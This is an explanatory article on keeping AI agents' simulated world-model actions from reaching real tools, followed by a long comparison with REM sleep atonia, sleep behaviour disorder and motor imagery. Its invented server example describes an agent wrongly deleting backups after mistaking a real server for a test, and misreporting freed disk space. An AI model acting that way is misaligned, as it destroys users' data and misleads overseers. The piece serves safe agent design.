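# Separating internal simulation from action in agents that plan with world models

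## How an agent plans by simulation and how a simulated action can become real

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on an environment, observing the result and using it to choose the next action. The environment can be a board game, the space around a robot or a company's computers. Many current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or send a message. The request has no effect until a second program, the *executor*, carries it out.

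Some actions are impossible to undo, and an agent does better if it can find out where an action leads before taking it. It can do this with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after a given action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which paired the controller with a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The division of labour is still much the same. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces a language model that imitates terminals, websites, phones and other digital environments, defines a policy as a mapping from a state to an action, and a world model as a mapping from a state and an action to the next state.

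Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, write the world model as a function:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ stands for the observations so far and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions, including the latest one, which the agent may only be considering. The hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks a prediction. On a server, the action might be a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and the prediction the text that the terminal would print. Since no real command has to run, the agent can add the prediction to the history, pick another action and query the model again. A chain of simulated actions with their predicted results is called a *rollout*. Much can go wrong if a program doesn't keep track of which observations are only predictions.

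### The planning loop

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) describes the whole procedure for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The procedure is the following loop.

1. **Propose.** From the task and its current picture of the state, the planner writes a tool call.
2. **Predict.** The call goes to the world model, which returns a simulated response. The planner updates its picture of the state as though the call had gone through, and the program files the call and the response in a trajectory kept for simulation. The planner then proposes the next call, until it stops or reaches a limit.
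3. **Compare.** Another language model, or a fixed search rule, selects the best plan from the simulated trajectory.
4. **Carry out.** The program sends the calls in the chosen plan to the real tools, one after another, and records the real responses in a second trajectory.

The *commit* is the step between comparing and carrying out that releases a planned action to the executor. The world model receives the tool call as a string of text in step 2, and the real tool receives the same call in step 4. Nothing in the call shows whether it is simulated, because that depends entirely on where the program sends it.

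Simulating actions first changes how an agent behaves, but does not always help it get more done. Ganapavarapu and Patel gave several agents 24 tasks, with the same language model as planner. An agent that simply acted and reacted to the results made an average of 7.04 real tool calls per task, and 77.7% of them succeeded. The agents that simulated first averaged between 1.46 and 2.83 calls, all of which succeeded. But a language model graded how well the agents fulfilled the tasks, and it gave the agent that didn't simulate 46.8% and the others 31.4% to 38.5%. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave destructive tools to future work, so their results cover few of the cases where simulating first would seem to help most.

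### Separate functions or one stream of text

Older planning agents come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and uses a model of its environment. Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991, uses the model to generate extra experience for training the policy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls this background planning, as opposed to planning at the moment of decision. The later Dreamer agents learned complex behaviour entirely inside imagined futures, as Zidan and colleagues recount.

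MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, also plans when it has to choose an action. Its predecessor AlphaZero needed the exact rules of the game to look ahead, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. MuZero learns a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions it uses. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function estimates from a hidden state how good the situation is and which moves look promising. In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations through these functions for each search. It then samples one action from the result of the search, and the environment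 receives only that action.

In such a system the search calls the dynamics function and never the environment, so a hypothetical move cannot reach the real board unless a programmer has made a mistake. Simulated results are also hard to confuse with real ones. The dynamics function returns numbers that need not resemble a board or a screen, and Hamrick and colleagues show that when MuZero stores experience for training, it puts the observed reward in one field and the search's estimates in others. Classical systems do not always separate their data this way. Dyna, for example, is designed to train its policy on simulated data much as if they were real, but it still simulates and acts through different functions.

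A language-model agent can work in the same way, as the agents in *MCP-Cosmos* do. The surrounding program calls one function in the simulation phase and another in the execution phase, regardless of what the language model writes. Other designs rely more on the model's text to separate simulation from execution. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), the agent writes a candidate action and an imagined next state into its reasoning, and then writes the action to execute.

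*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes actions, generates images of their results and chooses between them. Imagined and real observations enter the model through the same interface and are interchangeable. Only the sequence after the end-of-reasoning marker in the model's planning trace is meant to be executed.

One of Agima's test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single wrong push can trap a box permanently. For one version of the system, the researchers added at least one deliberate mistake to nearly three quarters of the training episodes. Each mistake consists of a push that provably makes the puzzle unsolvable, a picture of the outcome, and a rejection of the push. A plan in this format can therefore include moves that would make the puzzle unsolvable, written in the same four words (up, down, left, right) as the good moves. One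 marker separates these rejected moves from the moves the agent executes.

This design has advantages. When the researchers replaced Agima's imagined pictures with blank grey ones, its success on hard Sokoban puzzles fell from 40% to 1%, so the model was using the pictures to plan. After further training on task success alone, a version that had learned to compare plans began to imagine a second plan only when it predicted that the first would end badly, although nobody had demonstrated this to it. A fixed program that sets when to simulate would leave less room for the agent to learn such habits. The drawback is that predictions become useful by working like observations, and the better they do so, the easier it is to mistake one for the other.

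Makers of language world models push in the same direction. The prompt in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) orders the model to match the real environment's format exactly, without any commentary. Where the real environment would show content that the model cannot know, the model must produce something plausible in the right format and note this in a separate record of uncertainty. If that note goes missing, an invented file name looks just like a real one. (*MCP-Cosmos* is more relaxed and allows a simulated response to be a mere summary of what would happen.)

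The age of a design matters less than how it determines whether an action is real. MuZero and *MCP-Cosmos* use a fixed program for this, while Agima uses a piece of generated text.

### Choosing an action and a context

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, give a notation for agents that may simulate or act as they see fit, a freedom from which, as the title suggests, the agents they tested gained little. Let $E$ be the real environment, $W$ the world model and $T_t$ the trajectory, which is the record of what the agent has done and seen by step $t$. At each step the agent $A$ picks an action $a_t$ together with a context $c_t$:

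$$(c_t, a_t) = A(T_t), \qquad c_t \in \{E, W\}$$

If the agent picks $W$, the world model predicts what would follow from the real state $S_t$, and the real state stays as it was:

$$S^{\text{pred}}_{t+1} = W(S_t, a_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t$$

If the agent picks $E$, the real environment changes:

$$S_{t+1} = E(S_t, a_t)$$

In both cases the result goes into the same trajectory. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with an agent locked in a room, which can try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. In simulation, the door holds and the vent leads out, so the agent picks $E$ for the vent.

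In the prompts that implement the notation, $c_t$ is only a label. To simulate two pushes in Sokoban, the agent writes "Right, Right" and a description of the scene in a section labelled "world_model_call". To actually make those pushes, it writes "Right, Right" in a section labelled "answer". The set of prompts that requires simulation includes a warning, in capital letters, that simulating does not move the agent and that it still has to give a final answer.

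The notation is less consistent about how the trajectory stores results. In their equations, Qian and colleagues append a pair, the action and the state that followed, for both simulated and real steps. In their pseudocode, they append a triple that includes $c_t$, which marks where the entry came from for as long as it is kept. Without $c_t$, a reader has to work out the entry's source from the surrounding text.

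### Four failures on one server

*Execution leak*, *record leak*, *mode error* and *simulation side effect* are this reference's working terms for failures at the boundary between $W$ and $E$. These failures can occur even when every prediction is perfect. A wrong prediction alone does not count as one of them. In an example from Imgrund and colleagues of such a prediction error, a cleanup script deletes system files because the world model assumed a setting that the real machine lacks.

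In an invented example, an administrator tells an agent with shell access to free space on a server whose disk is 95% full. The agent considers deleting all backups more than ninety days old and simulates the deletion first. The world model predicts that this would free 400 gigabytes but leave no copy of last year's accounts in the backup directory. The agent decides to compress some log files instead. If all goes well, the log files shrink and the backups stay where they are.

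In an **execution leak**, the executor carries out an action that the agent meant only to simulate. ("Meant" refers to how the agent's own plan describes the action and implies nothing about hidden intentions.) The agent picks $c_t = W$, but the action reaches $E$ anyway. On the server, the old backups are deleted even though the agent only simulated the deletion and then rejected it. One possible cause is the parser, the program that extracts tool calls from the model's text. It may scan the reasoning as well as the final answer and forward every command it finds. Another possible cause is the text itself, where the reasoning describes a simulation but the next line puts the deletion under the label for real actions. This second kind of leak is harder to stop because the executor receives a well-formed request marked $E$, and the only trace of $W$ is in the sentence before it. The agent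 may not notice the leak afterwards, because it expected a predicted directory listing and a real one looks the same.

A **record leak** occurs when an imagined result is stored or used as an observed one. In the notation, $S^{\text{pred}}$ enters the trajectory without its mark, or loses the mark later, and the agent then treats it as a state of $E$. Suppose the agent plans more carefully and simulates copying the old backups to a second machine before deleting them. The world model predicts a message that the copy succeeded. Twenty steps later, the agent condenses its history to save room and writes "old backups copied" in the summary. It then deletes the originals. This time the agent chose $E$ on purpose and the executor did what it asked, but no copy exists.

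In a **mode error**, the agent is wrong about whether its environment is real or simulated. The notation of Qian and colleagues has no symbol for this error because it rests on the assumption that an agent that picks $E$ knows what $E$ is. For example, an agent might see the word "test" in a server's name, left over from some earlier use, and conclude that it is in an exercise where its actions have no real effects. It then deletes the backups to see how much space that frees. The label is correct, the parser works and the trajectory is accurate, so a check that only compares labels with destinations will allow the deletion. If the agent instead mistakes a simulation for reality, no backups are lost, but it may report that it has freed disk space when the disk is as full as before.

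A **simulation side effect** occurs when simulating an action changes the outside world or reveals something to it. The line $S_{t+1} = S_t$ in the notation is an assumption about $W$, and it can be false. In their interactive tasks, Qian and colleagues used a clone of the environment in place of a learned world model, which is harmless when the environment is a small puzzle. But cloning the backups onto a disk that is 95% full, to rehearse deleting them, could use up the remaining space and crash the server during the rehearsal.

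Other side effects leak information. If the world model runs on another company's computers, a query about the backups sends that company their names and perhaps customers' names. Imgrund and colleagues describe a related danger. A world model that keeps track of a server holds the full history of actions in its context, so a temporary key stays there after the real server has deleted it, and an attacker may be able to extract it. The attacker doesn't need to see the world model's output, because whether the agent goes on to execute a command can reveal information. These leaks leave the backups intact, and the executor's log would look normal.

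## How the sleeping brain keeps dreamed movements from the muscles

The human brain has to prevent something like an execution leak every night. The motor cortex, where commands for voluntary movement start, stays active during REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and most vivid dreaming. According to *REM Sleep at its Core* (Fraigne, Torontali and colleagues, 2015), the nerve cells that carry those commands to the spinal cord are highly active in both waking and REM sleep. Yet a healthy person who dreams of running lies almost still, because the brainstem removes nearly all muscle tone, a state called atonia.

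Dreaming differs from planning in that a dreamer doesn't usually compare several imagined actions and then commit to the best one. Nerve cells also have little in common with tool calls. Designers can draw ideas for agents from the sleeping brain, but they need other evidence that those designs would work.

### A block at the last stage before the muscle

A muscle contracts when its motoneurons fire. These nerve cells are in the spinal cord and brainstem, and every signal to move a muscle passes through them, whether it begins as a decision, a reflex or a dream. Atonia acts directly on the motoneurons through a short chain of cells.

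1. As REM sleep sets in, a small group of cells in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, becomes active. Anatomists call it the sublaterodorsal nucleus in rodents and usually the subcoeruleus in humans.
2. Most of these cells release glutamate, a transmitter that excites other nerve cells. Their fibres run to the ventromedial medulla, at the lower end of the brainstem, and excite cells there.
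3. The cells in the medulla release GABA and glycine, two inhibitory transmitters, onto the motoneurons.
4. The voltage inside the motoneurons drops further below the level at which they fire, so most commands from above have no effect.

Michael Chase's group measured the last step with electrodes inside the spinal motoneurons of unanaesthetised cats. From non-REM to REM sleep, the average voltage fell from −57.4 to −66.5 millivolts, and the average current needed to make a motoneuron fire rose from 9.4 to 14.9 nanoamperes (Fenik, 2018, *Contribution of Neurochemical Inputs to the Decrease of Motoneuron Excitability*). The path to the muscle therefore stays intact, and a strong enough command can still get through.

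Some movements do reach the muscles, even in healthy sleepers. *Pathophysiology of REM sleep behaviour disorder* (Alpin, Jovanoski and colleagues, 2026) divides REM sleep into two alternating states. In the tonic state, which makes up 80 to 90% of REM sleep, the eyes are still and the muscles slack. In the phasic state, the eyes dart about and the hands and feet twitch. Fraigne and colleagues trace the twitches to brief releases of glutamate onto the motoneurons, which outweigh the inhibition. Twitches may be useful, since in newborn rats they drive the activity and development of the motor cortex.

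The block also spares some muscles altogether. Uchida, Soya and colleagues (2021), in *A Discrete Glycinergic Neuronal Population in the Ventromedial Medulla*, traced the fibres of the relevant medullary cells in mice to motoneurons throughout the spinal cord and brainstem, but not to those that move the eyes. A dreamer's eyes can therefore move freely, which does no harm. The diaphragm also has to keep working so that the sleeper can breathe.

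The block depends on the brain's state and applies to every command that reaches the motoneurons, whatever its source, so dreamed commands don't need to be marked as such. Agima, by contrast, relies on a marker in its own text, and misplacing that marker could let a bad move through.

### Removing the block in animals

The neurophysiologist Michel Jouvet and his colleague Delorme produced REM sleep with movement in cats in 1965, some twenty years before doctors identified the corresponding disorder in people. *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder* (Högl, Arnulf and colleagues, 2022) recounts this work and what followed. To find the source of atonia, Sastre and Jouvet injected ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells, into various brainstem nuclei. When they destroyed the cats' equivalent of the subcoeruleus, the animals made predatory attacks, raged, fled and groomed themselves during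 REM sleep. The cats may have been acting out dreams of hunting and fighting, but this can't be confirmed because cats can't report their dreams.

Destroying a nucleus also removes its cells' other functions. Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, used a more selective method at the next stage of the pathway. They injected the ventromedial medulla of seven rats with a virus carrying a piece of RNA that stopped the cells from making a protein they need to package GABA and glycine for release. The cells survived but could no longer inhibit the motoneurons. Five control rats received a virus without this effect. Thirty days after the injections, the researchers compared the two groups' brain waves, neck-muscle activity and movements on video.

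| Measure in REM sleep | Control rats | Treated rats |
|---|---|---|
| Neck-muscle activity relative to non-REM sleep | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| Movements per minute | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Average length of a movement | 0.30 s | 0.49 s |
| Share of REM sleep with movement | 0.6% | 6.1% |

Most of the treated rats' movements were loose jerks of the head, limbs or tail. Occasionally a rat with its eyes closed seemed to search the wood chips for food, run or jump, and some rats woke when they hit the cage wall. The same animals walked, groomed and explored normally while awake, and they showed no unusual movements in non-REM sleep. The medullary cells thus seem to block movement specifically during REM sleep and to play little part in ordinary control of movement.

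Even so, the treated rats lay still for almost 94% of their REM sleep. Removing the inhibition does not by itself produce movement, because something also has to excite the motoneurons. A faulty block can therefore go unnoticed while few commands arrive. In the rats, almost half of the abnormal movements came in the last third of a REM episode, when natural twitches also peak.

Researchers disagree about whether the medulla alone produces the muscle atonia of REM sleep. Krenzer, Anaclet and colleagues (2011), in *Brainstem and Spinal Cord Circuitry Regulating REM Sleep and Muscle Atonia*, concluded from experiments in mice that inhibitory cells within the spinal cord contribute. Valencia Garcia and colleagues looked for such cells in rats that were catching up on REM sleep after three days without it. They used c-Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In one medullary nucleus,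 82.5% of the recently active cells were inhibitory glycine cells. In the disputed part of the spinal cord, the figure was about 15%, though it reached 78% in rats that had walked on a treadmill. They took this to mean that the spinal cells serve walking and have no primary role in atonia.

The rat experiment shows that normal atonia needs the medullary cells, but there may be a second source of inhibition. Silencing inhibitory cells in the spinal cord of the neck makes mice jerk in REM sleep, and two earlier attempts to silence cells in the medulla of mice left atonia intact. Valencia Garcia and colleagues attribute those two results to injections that missed the crucial area or affected only some of the cells. Eight years later, Alpin and colleagues still included both the medulla and the spinal cord in the circuit.

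Recent work has identified the cells at the start of the chain more precisely. *A pontine-medullary loop crucial for REM sleep* (2024) describes neurons in the pons of mice that make a protein called Crhbp and send fibres to the medulla. Some medullary cells send fibres back, so the two regions stimulate each other and promote REM sleep. When the researchers destroyed the Crhbp neurons, the mice slept less and their atonia weakened. In a follow-up study, summarised in WPI-IIIS's *Identification of Neurons that Act as a Switch for REM Sleep* (2025), researchers recorded from these neurons in living mice. Some were silent during waking and began to fire just before REM sleep started. If they also trigger atonia, the brain begins to block signals to the muscles before the dreaming stage is fully under way. It would also be sensible for an agent to begin blocking its actions before it starts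 simulating.

### How many mechanisms hold a muscle still

A block that depends on a single transmitter might fail whenever a drug or disease interferes with it. The best-known evidence that atonia has some redundancy comes from Brooks and Peever's study of the chewing muscles of rats. Society for Neuroscience's *Study Identifies How Muscles Are Paralyzed During Sleep* (2012) describes how they recorded the muscles' electrical activity during sleep while using drugs to block receptors on the motoneurons. Earlier research had pointed to two fast-acting receptor types, one for glycine and one for GABA (GABA-A), but blocking both left the muscles paralyzed. Muscle tone returned in REM sleep only when the researchers also blocked GABA-B, a separate and slower receptor system.

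Fenik reanalysed these data and came to a different conclusion. The drugs made the chewing muscles more active in every state, including waking, so a rise in REM sleep alone doesn't show that they removed anything specific to REM sleep. Let $N$ be muscle activity in non-REM sleep and $R$ activity in REM sleep, with the subscript "con" for values before the drugs and "ant" for values after them. Fenik calculates how much the blocked receptors contribute to the drop from non-REM to REM sleep as

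$$RC = \frac{R_{\text{ant}} \cdot \dfrac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{ant}}} - R_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}} - R_{\text{con}}} \times 100\%$$

The fraction in the numerator corrects for the general rise in activity. A result of 100% would mean that the drugs eliminated the drop, and 0% would mean that they had no effect on it.

With all three receptor types blocked, muscle tone came back in the sense that activity in REM sleep rose from 0.672 to 1.00 in arbitrary units, about the level of non-REM sleep before the drugs (0.977). But activity in non-REM sleep rose far more, from 0.977 to 3.82. REM sleep therefore lowered the muscles' activity by 31% before the drugs and by 74% with them. The formula gives −136%, which Fenik counts as zero. *Revisiting Antagonist Effects in Hypoglossal Nucleus* likewise concludes that the mechanism in the chewing muscles remains uncertain.

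Brooks and Peever showed that restoring the muscle to a given level of activity requires blocking several receptor types. Fenik's calculation addresses a different question, whether REM sleep still quietened the muscle with all three types blocked, and suggests that it did, by some other means. If so, the chewing muscles have an unidentified safeguard, which strengthens the case for redundancy but weakens the case for GABA and glycine as its components.

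The mechanism differs between muscles. In the spinal motoneurons of Chase's cats, a drug that blocks only glycine receptors abolished 85% of the voltage drop and the whole rise in the current required for firing, so glycine seems to cause nearly all of the inhibition there. *Mechanisms of upper airway muscle control in sleep reveal therapeutic targets* (2026) reports that GABA and glycine contribute little in the throat and tongue. These muscles go slack mainly because excitatory signals such as noradrenaline decline and because acetylcholine inhibits the motoneurons through a different kind of receptor. In rats, Fenik attributes about two thirds of the drop in tongue muscle activity during REM sleep to the loss of noradrenaline. A slack throat can close and interrupt breathing, as it does in obstructive sleep apnoea.

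The sleeping brain may also suppress movement before commands reach the motoneurons. Alpin and colleagues mention early studies in cats that pointed to two systems in REM sleep. One inhibits the motoneurons, and the other inhibits the centres that generate walking and similar movements, so that fewer commands arise. Layered gates in software can combine the same two approaches.

### When the block fails in people

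In REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), atonia fails and sleepers move. Carlos Schenck and Mark Mahowald described the first series of patients in 1986 and saw the connection with Jouvet's cats. Högl and colleagues write that bed partners report yelling, swearing, laughing, punching, kicking and jumps out of bed, all with the eyes closed. Patients injure themselves and the people next to them. The dreams they recall are often short and frightening, with an unknown person attacking or chasing them. Many patients believe they sleep well and don't know about their episodes until someone tells them.

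The violent scenes are also unrepresentative, because most movements on sleep-laboratory video are small jerks that are easy to miss without a careful search. Högl and colleagues estimate that the disorder affects 0.5 to 1% of people over sixty, and Alpin and colleagues put it at about 1% of those over fifty. In some sleep clinics, four out of five patients are men, yet well-designed population studies show no difference between the sexes. Men tend to have more violent episodes, so they or their partners are probably quicker to seek help.

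Several kinds of evidence place the damage in the same region as in the animals. RBD can begin suddenly after a stroke, a tumour or inflammation in the pons. Alpin and colleagues describe a 51-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis in remission, whose RBD appeared when a large lesion developed at the back of the pons. Such cases are informative because the rest of the brain may be largely healthy. Autopsies are harder to interpret because they have shown more widespread disease. Pathologists have examined only five people who had RBD and no other diagnosed neurological illness, all men, and all five had the protein deposits of a wider brain disease. *A pontine-medullary loop crucial for REM sleep* reports that patients with both Parkinson's disease and RBD had lost many of their Crhbp neurons, and that the remaining ones contained such deposits.

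Hirose, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Tegmental atrophy in isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, reported a similar pattern in living patients. The relevant nuclei are too small to see on an ordinary scan, so the researchers built a detailed atlas from ten donated brainstems and used it to compare scans of 98 patients and 114 controls. Of the seven nuclei compared, the probable human counterpart of the sublaterodorsal nucleus had shrunk most clearly. Among the 23 patients with detailed sleep recordings, those in whom this nucleus was smaller tended to have more REM sleep without atonia (a correlation of −0.49). The difference in its size between patients and controls was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations, which would leave roughly a third of patients above the control average. The finding supports the circuit as an explanation for the disorder, but a scan of this kind could not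 be used to diagnose an individual. Anatomists still disagree about which human nucleus corresponds to the one in rodents.

Drugs can weaken the block too. *Antidepressant medications have differential effects on REM sleep without atonia* (2026) links raised muscle activity in REM sleep to common antidepressants that act on serotonin and noradrenaline. Brainstem cells that normally fall silent in REM sleep may stay active under these drugs and interfere with atonia. According to the article, the drugs probably mostly reveal a disorder that was already developing.

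Doctors treat RBD with clonazepam or melatonin, which make the episodes milder and less frequent. They also advise patients to make the bedroom safer, which limits the harm from movements that still occur.

### Measuring REM sleep without atonia

Diagnosing RBD requires a night in a sleep laboratory with polysomnography, a combined recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. Högl and colleagues recommend the Sleep Innsbruck Barcelona (SINBAR) group's scoring method, which uses electrodes on the chin and on a muscle in each forearm that bends the fingers. Scorers divide REM sleep into segments and mark those with muscle activity. They count any activity on the chin, sustained or brief, but only brief bursts on the forearms. The result indicates RBD if they mark at least 27% of thirty-second segments, or at least 32% of three-second segments.

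These cut-offs are far above zero because healthy sleepers twitch, and requiring complete stillness would classify almost everyone as a patient. Arm activity distinguishes patients from healthy people better than leg activity does. The best-tested automatic method, the REM atonia index, saves hours of work but measures only the chin, so it would miss activity confined to the arms.

A high score is not enough for a diagnosis, and some people with high scores hardly move. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine also requires disruptive or potentially harmful behaviour, which can appear on video or in a bed partner's account. Guidelines from the International RBD Study Group are stricter and require at least one episode on video. A single quiet night doesn't rule the disorder out, because muscle activity and behaviour vary from night to night.

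### RBD as an early sign of disease

Most patients who go to a clinic with RBD alone later develop a disease in which the protein α-synuclein builds up in nerve cells. Högl and colleagues cite a fifteen-year study in which about 45% of patients developed Parkinson's disease, another 45% developed dementia with Lewy bodies and 5% developed multiple system atrophy, a rarer disorder that affects movement and functions such as blood pressure.

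Other estimates are lower. Högl and colleagues also give an average rate of 6.3% of patients per year. If that rate stayed constant, 48% would fall ill within ten years and 62% within fifteen. Hirose and colleagues cite cohorts in which 60 to 76% fell ill within ten years of diagnosis. The studies evidently followed different groups of patients, and people whose RBD is too mild to bring them to a clinic may have a better outlook. The 95% total looks like the upper end of the range, but even the lower figures mean that most patients eventually fall ill.

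One explanation is that the deposits often start low in the brainstem and spread upwards, reaching the atonia circuit years before they reach the cells whose loss causes the tremor and slowness of Parkinson's disease. A failure to block movement during sleep can then be the first visible sign of damage that will later affect waking life.

### Acting out dreams, or dreaming around movements

RBD is usually described as "dream enactment", which implies that the dream causes the movement. On this account, the sleeper dreams of a fight, the motor cortex sends the commands for a punch, and the arm moves because atonia has failed. In a rival account, the brainstem first makes the arm jerk, the sleeping brain then registers the sensation, and the dream takes on a fight that makes sense of it.

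The main evidence for enactment is complicated behaviour. Högl and colleagues point out that patients sing and give long speeches, which strongly suggests that the motor cortex controls these actions. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity in REM sleep show patterns in the motor cortex like those of voluntary movement, and one imaging study that Alpin and colleagues cite found increased blood flow there during an episode. People with Parkinson's disease who are slow and stiff by day also often move quite normally during RBD episodes. Some researchers therefore suggest that in REM sleep the motor cortex can bypass the damaged circuits that slow these patients when awake. Others find the Parkinson's observation less convincing, since a command that starts in the brainstem might bypass those circuits too.

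On the other side, Fraigne and colleagues review evidence that movements in REM sleep don't need the motor cortex. Twitches continue after the fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord are destroyed, and in animals after a cut separates the pons from everything above it. They also occur in people who have lost their cortex. Fraigne and colleagues' own group activated cells in the red nucleus, a structure in the midbrain, and produced excessive twitching in REM sleep that resembled RBD. In newborn rats, twitches drive the motor cortex. This complicates the case for enactment because, if the same happens in adult patients, activity in the motor cortex during an episode could be a result of the movement.

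Much of the disagreement over whether the dream or the movement comes first arises because people are arguing about different movements. Animals without a cortex still twitch, which shows that a jerk needs no dream, and most movements in RBD are jerks. But this twitching doesn't show that the brainstem alone can produce speech. For small jerks, the idea that the movement comes first is at least as plausible as the idea that the dream does. It is hard to defend for singing and talking, though a shared source could produce the dream and the behaviour together. Reports from sleepers woken after an episode can't easily settle the question, because a dream of a fight fits a punch equally well whichever came first. Precise timing of cortical activity, muscle activity and sensation would be more useful.

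Loss of atonia and dream enactment are also partly separate. In 2007, Boeve and colleagues proposed that different networks control atonia and dream enactment, because some people lose atonia without ever acting out their dreams. Alpin and colleagues regard the two as overlapping. Loss of atonia probably reflects damage to the pathway from the pons to the medulla, whereas complex behaviour also requires the release of other networks for movement and emotion. *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration* (2026) also describes the kind of movement as depending on the location and extent of the damage.

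The dispute affects how far RBD resembles a leak in an agent. If the dream comes first, a simulated action has reached the body, which is an execution leak in the strict sense. If the movement comes first, the failed block has let through a stray command from outside the simulation, and the dream is a false explanation added afterwards. A check in front of the motoneurons stops the movement in both cases, while making dreams less violent would help only in the first.

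### Paralysis while awake

A block can also operate at the wrong time. During waking, the brain has to hold back some movements, including ones a person imagines, while allowing others. Atonia is not nearly selective enough for this, and it is disabling when it occurs during waking.

In sleep paralysis, a person who is falling asleep or waking up is conscious but briefly unable to move. In cataplexy, which occurs during the day, muscle tone suddenly drops while the person stays conscious, usually after laughter, delight or surprise. An attack can range from slight weakness in the face to a complete collapse lasting several minutes. Cataplexy is a symptom of narcolepsy, which affects about three million people worldwide, and results from the loss of cells in the hypothalamus that produce orexin, a transmitter that stabilises waking.

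*Narcolepsy and rapid eye movement sleep* (2024) explains how laughter might lead to paralysis. During waking and non-REM sleep, cells in and near the midbrain inhibit the sublaterodorsal nucleus, which prevents atonia. Orexin excites these cells, while the amygdala inhibits them. A strong emotion activates both the orexin cells and the amygdala, and in a healthy brain the two effects balance. Without orexin, the amygdala's inhibition is stronger, so the midbrain cells stop firing, the sublaterodorsal nucleus becomes active and the muscles go slack.

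Uchida and colleagues tested whether cataplexy uses the same cells as normal atonia. They silenced the glycine cells of the medulla in mice by making them produce part of the tetanus toxin, which prevents the release of transmitters. Healthy mice then had REM sleep without atonia, and narcoleptic mice spent much less time in episodes resembling cataplexy. The same happened when the researchers silenced only the input from the sublaterodorsal nucleus. Weakening the block made unwanted paralysis rarer, but it also removed the protection during dreams. Loosening an agent's gate so that it stops fewer legitimate actions similarly weakens its protection against carrying out simulated ones.

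It may be possible to reduce cataplexy without dismantling the block on movement. Lee, Fraigne and Peever (2026), in *GABA neurons in the sublaterodorsal tegmental nucleus suppress wakefulness*, used light to control a different set of cells in the same nucleus of the pons, those that release GABA. Switching them off woke healthy mice from both REM and non-REM sleep, and in narcoleptic mice it prevented both cataplexy and sleep attacks, in which non-REM sleep breaks into waking. Switching them on triggered sleep attacks. Switching the cells off probably works by strengthening the waking state, which could leave the block intact.

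*Narcolepsy as an immune-associated hypothalamic encephalopathy* (2026) notes, however, that cataplexy differs from REM atonia in its brain waves and in how it responds to drugs. *Narcolepsy and rapid eye movement sleep* cites mice that lacked both orexin and a protein that transports serotonin. Their cataplexy was suppressed, yet they had more REM sleep than before. The brain apparently has more than one way to trigger the same final block on the muscles.

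The same person can be paralyzed at times while awake and move during dreams. Alpin and colleagues report that between 7 and 63% of people with narcolepsy also have RBD, depending on the study. Someone with both may collapse when a friend tells a joke and then kick out in a dream that night. The fault is more likely to be in the signals that tie the block to the state of the brain, because a block that was simply too strong or too weak could not explain both symptoms.

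## How the waking brain imagines a movement without making it

A tennis player can mentally rehearse a serve while walking to the court, so the waking brain has to hold back the serve without stopping the legs. Atonia, the muscle paralysis of REM sleep, could not do this. Waking imagination is therefore a closer comparison than dreaming for an agent that alternates between planning and acting. Researchers disagree more, however, about how the waking brain holds back imagined movements than about how atonia works.

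*Motor imagery* means deliberately imagining a movement without making it. Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues (2012) distinguish two main forms in *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands*. In visual imagery people picture the movement, and in kinaesthetic imagery they imagine how it feels, including the force and effort. Kinaesthetic imagery shares more of its brain activity with real movement, and researchers asked participants to use it in most of the experiments below.

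### Too weak to move, or held back

*Inhibition in motor imagery* (Rieger, Dahm and Koch, 2016) gives three explanations of why the body stays still when someone imagines moving. In the simplest, people know in advance that they won't move, so the motor system runs the movement too weakly to reach the threshold for a muscle contraction, and nothing has to be blocked.

The second explanation is global inhibition, in which the brain prepares a real command but suppresses all motor output for as long as the imagery lasts. The third is specific inhibition, which might hold back only the body part that would move, such as the left hand, or only the exact action, such as the left hand reaching for a particular button.

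These mechanisms could operate together, but they have different weaknesses. A weak signal may produce a movement if something amplifies it. Global inhibition interferes with anything else the person wants to do, and specific inhibition must act on the right target every time.

### What reaches the spinal cord and the muscles

If some of the command reaches the muscles, electrodes placed on them should detect it. Guillot and colleagues list 22 studies that found no muscle activity during imagery and 19 that found some, in at least some participants. When there is activity, it often fits the imagined movement. People who imagined lifting nine kilograms had more activity in the biceps than people who imagined lifting half that weight, and the arm they imagined using was more active than the other.

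The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod attributed such traces to incomplete inhibition of a motor command. But a command that was weak from the start could leave the same traces, so muscle recordings can't show which explanation is correct.

The 22 studies that found no muscle activity are also weaker counterevidence than they first appear. In one, participants who showed slight muscle activity had to concentrate until they could imagine the movement without it. In another, only participants with low muscle activity were scanned. Electrodes on the skin can miss faint signals, and most of the 22 studies used simple laboratory movements, while the studies that did find activity more often used goal-directed ones such as sports skills. Even so, no study has found the three-part sequence of muscle activity that accompanies a real movement, so whatever reaches the muscles is not a complete movement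 on a smaller scale.

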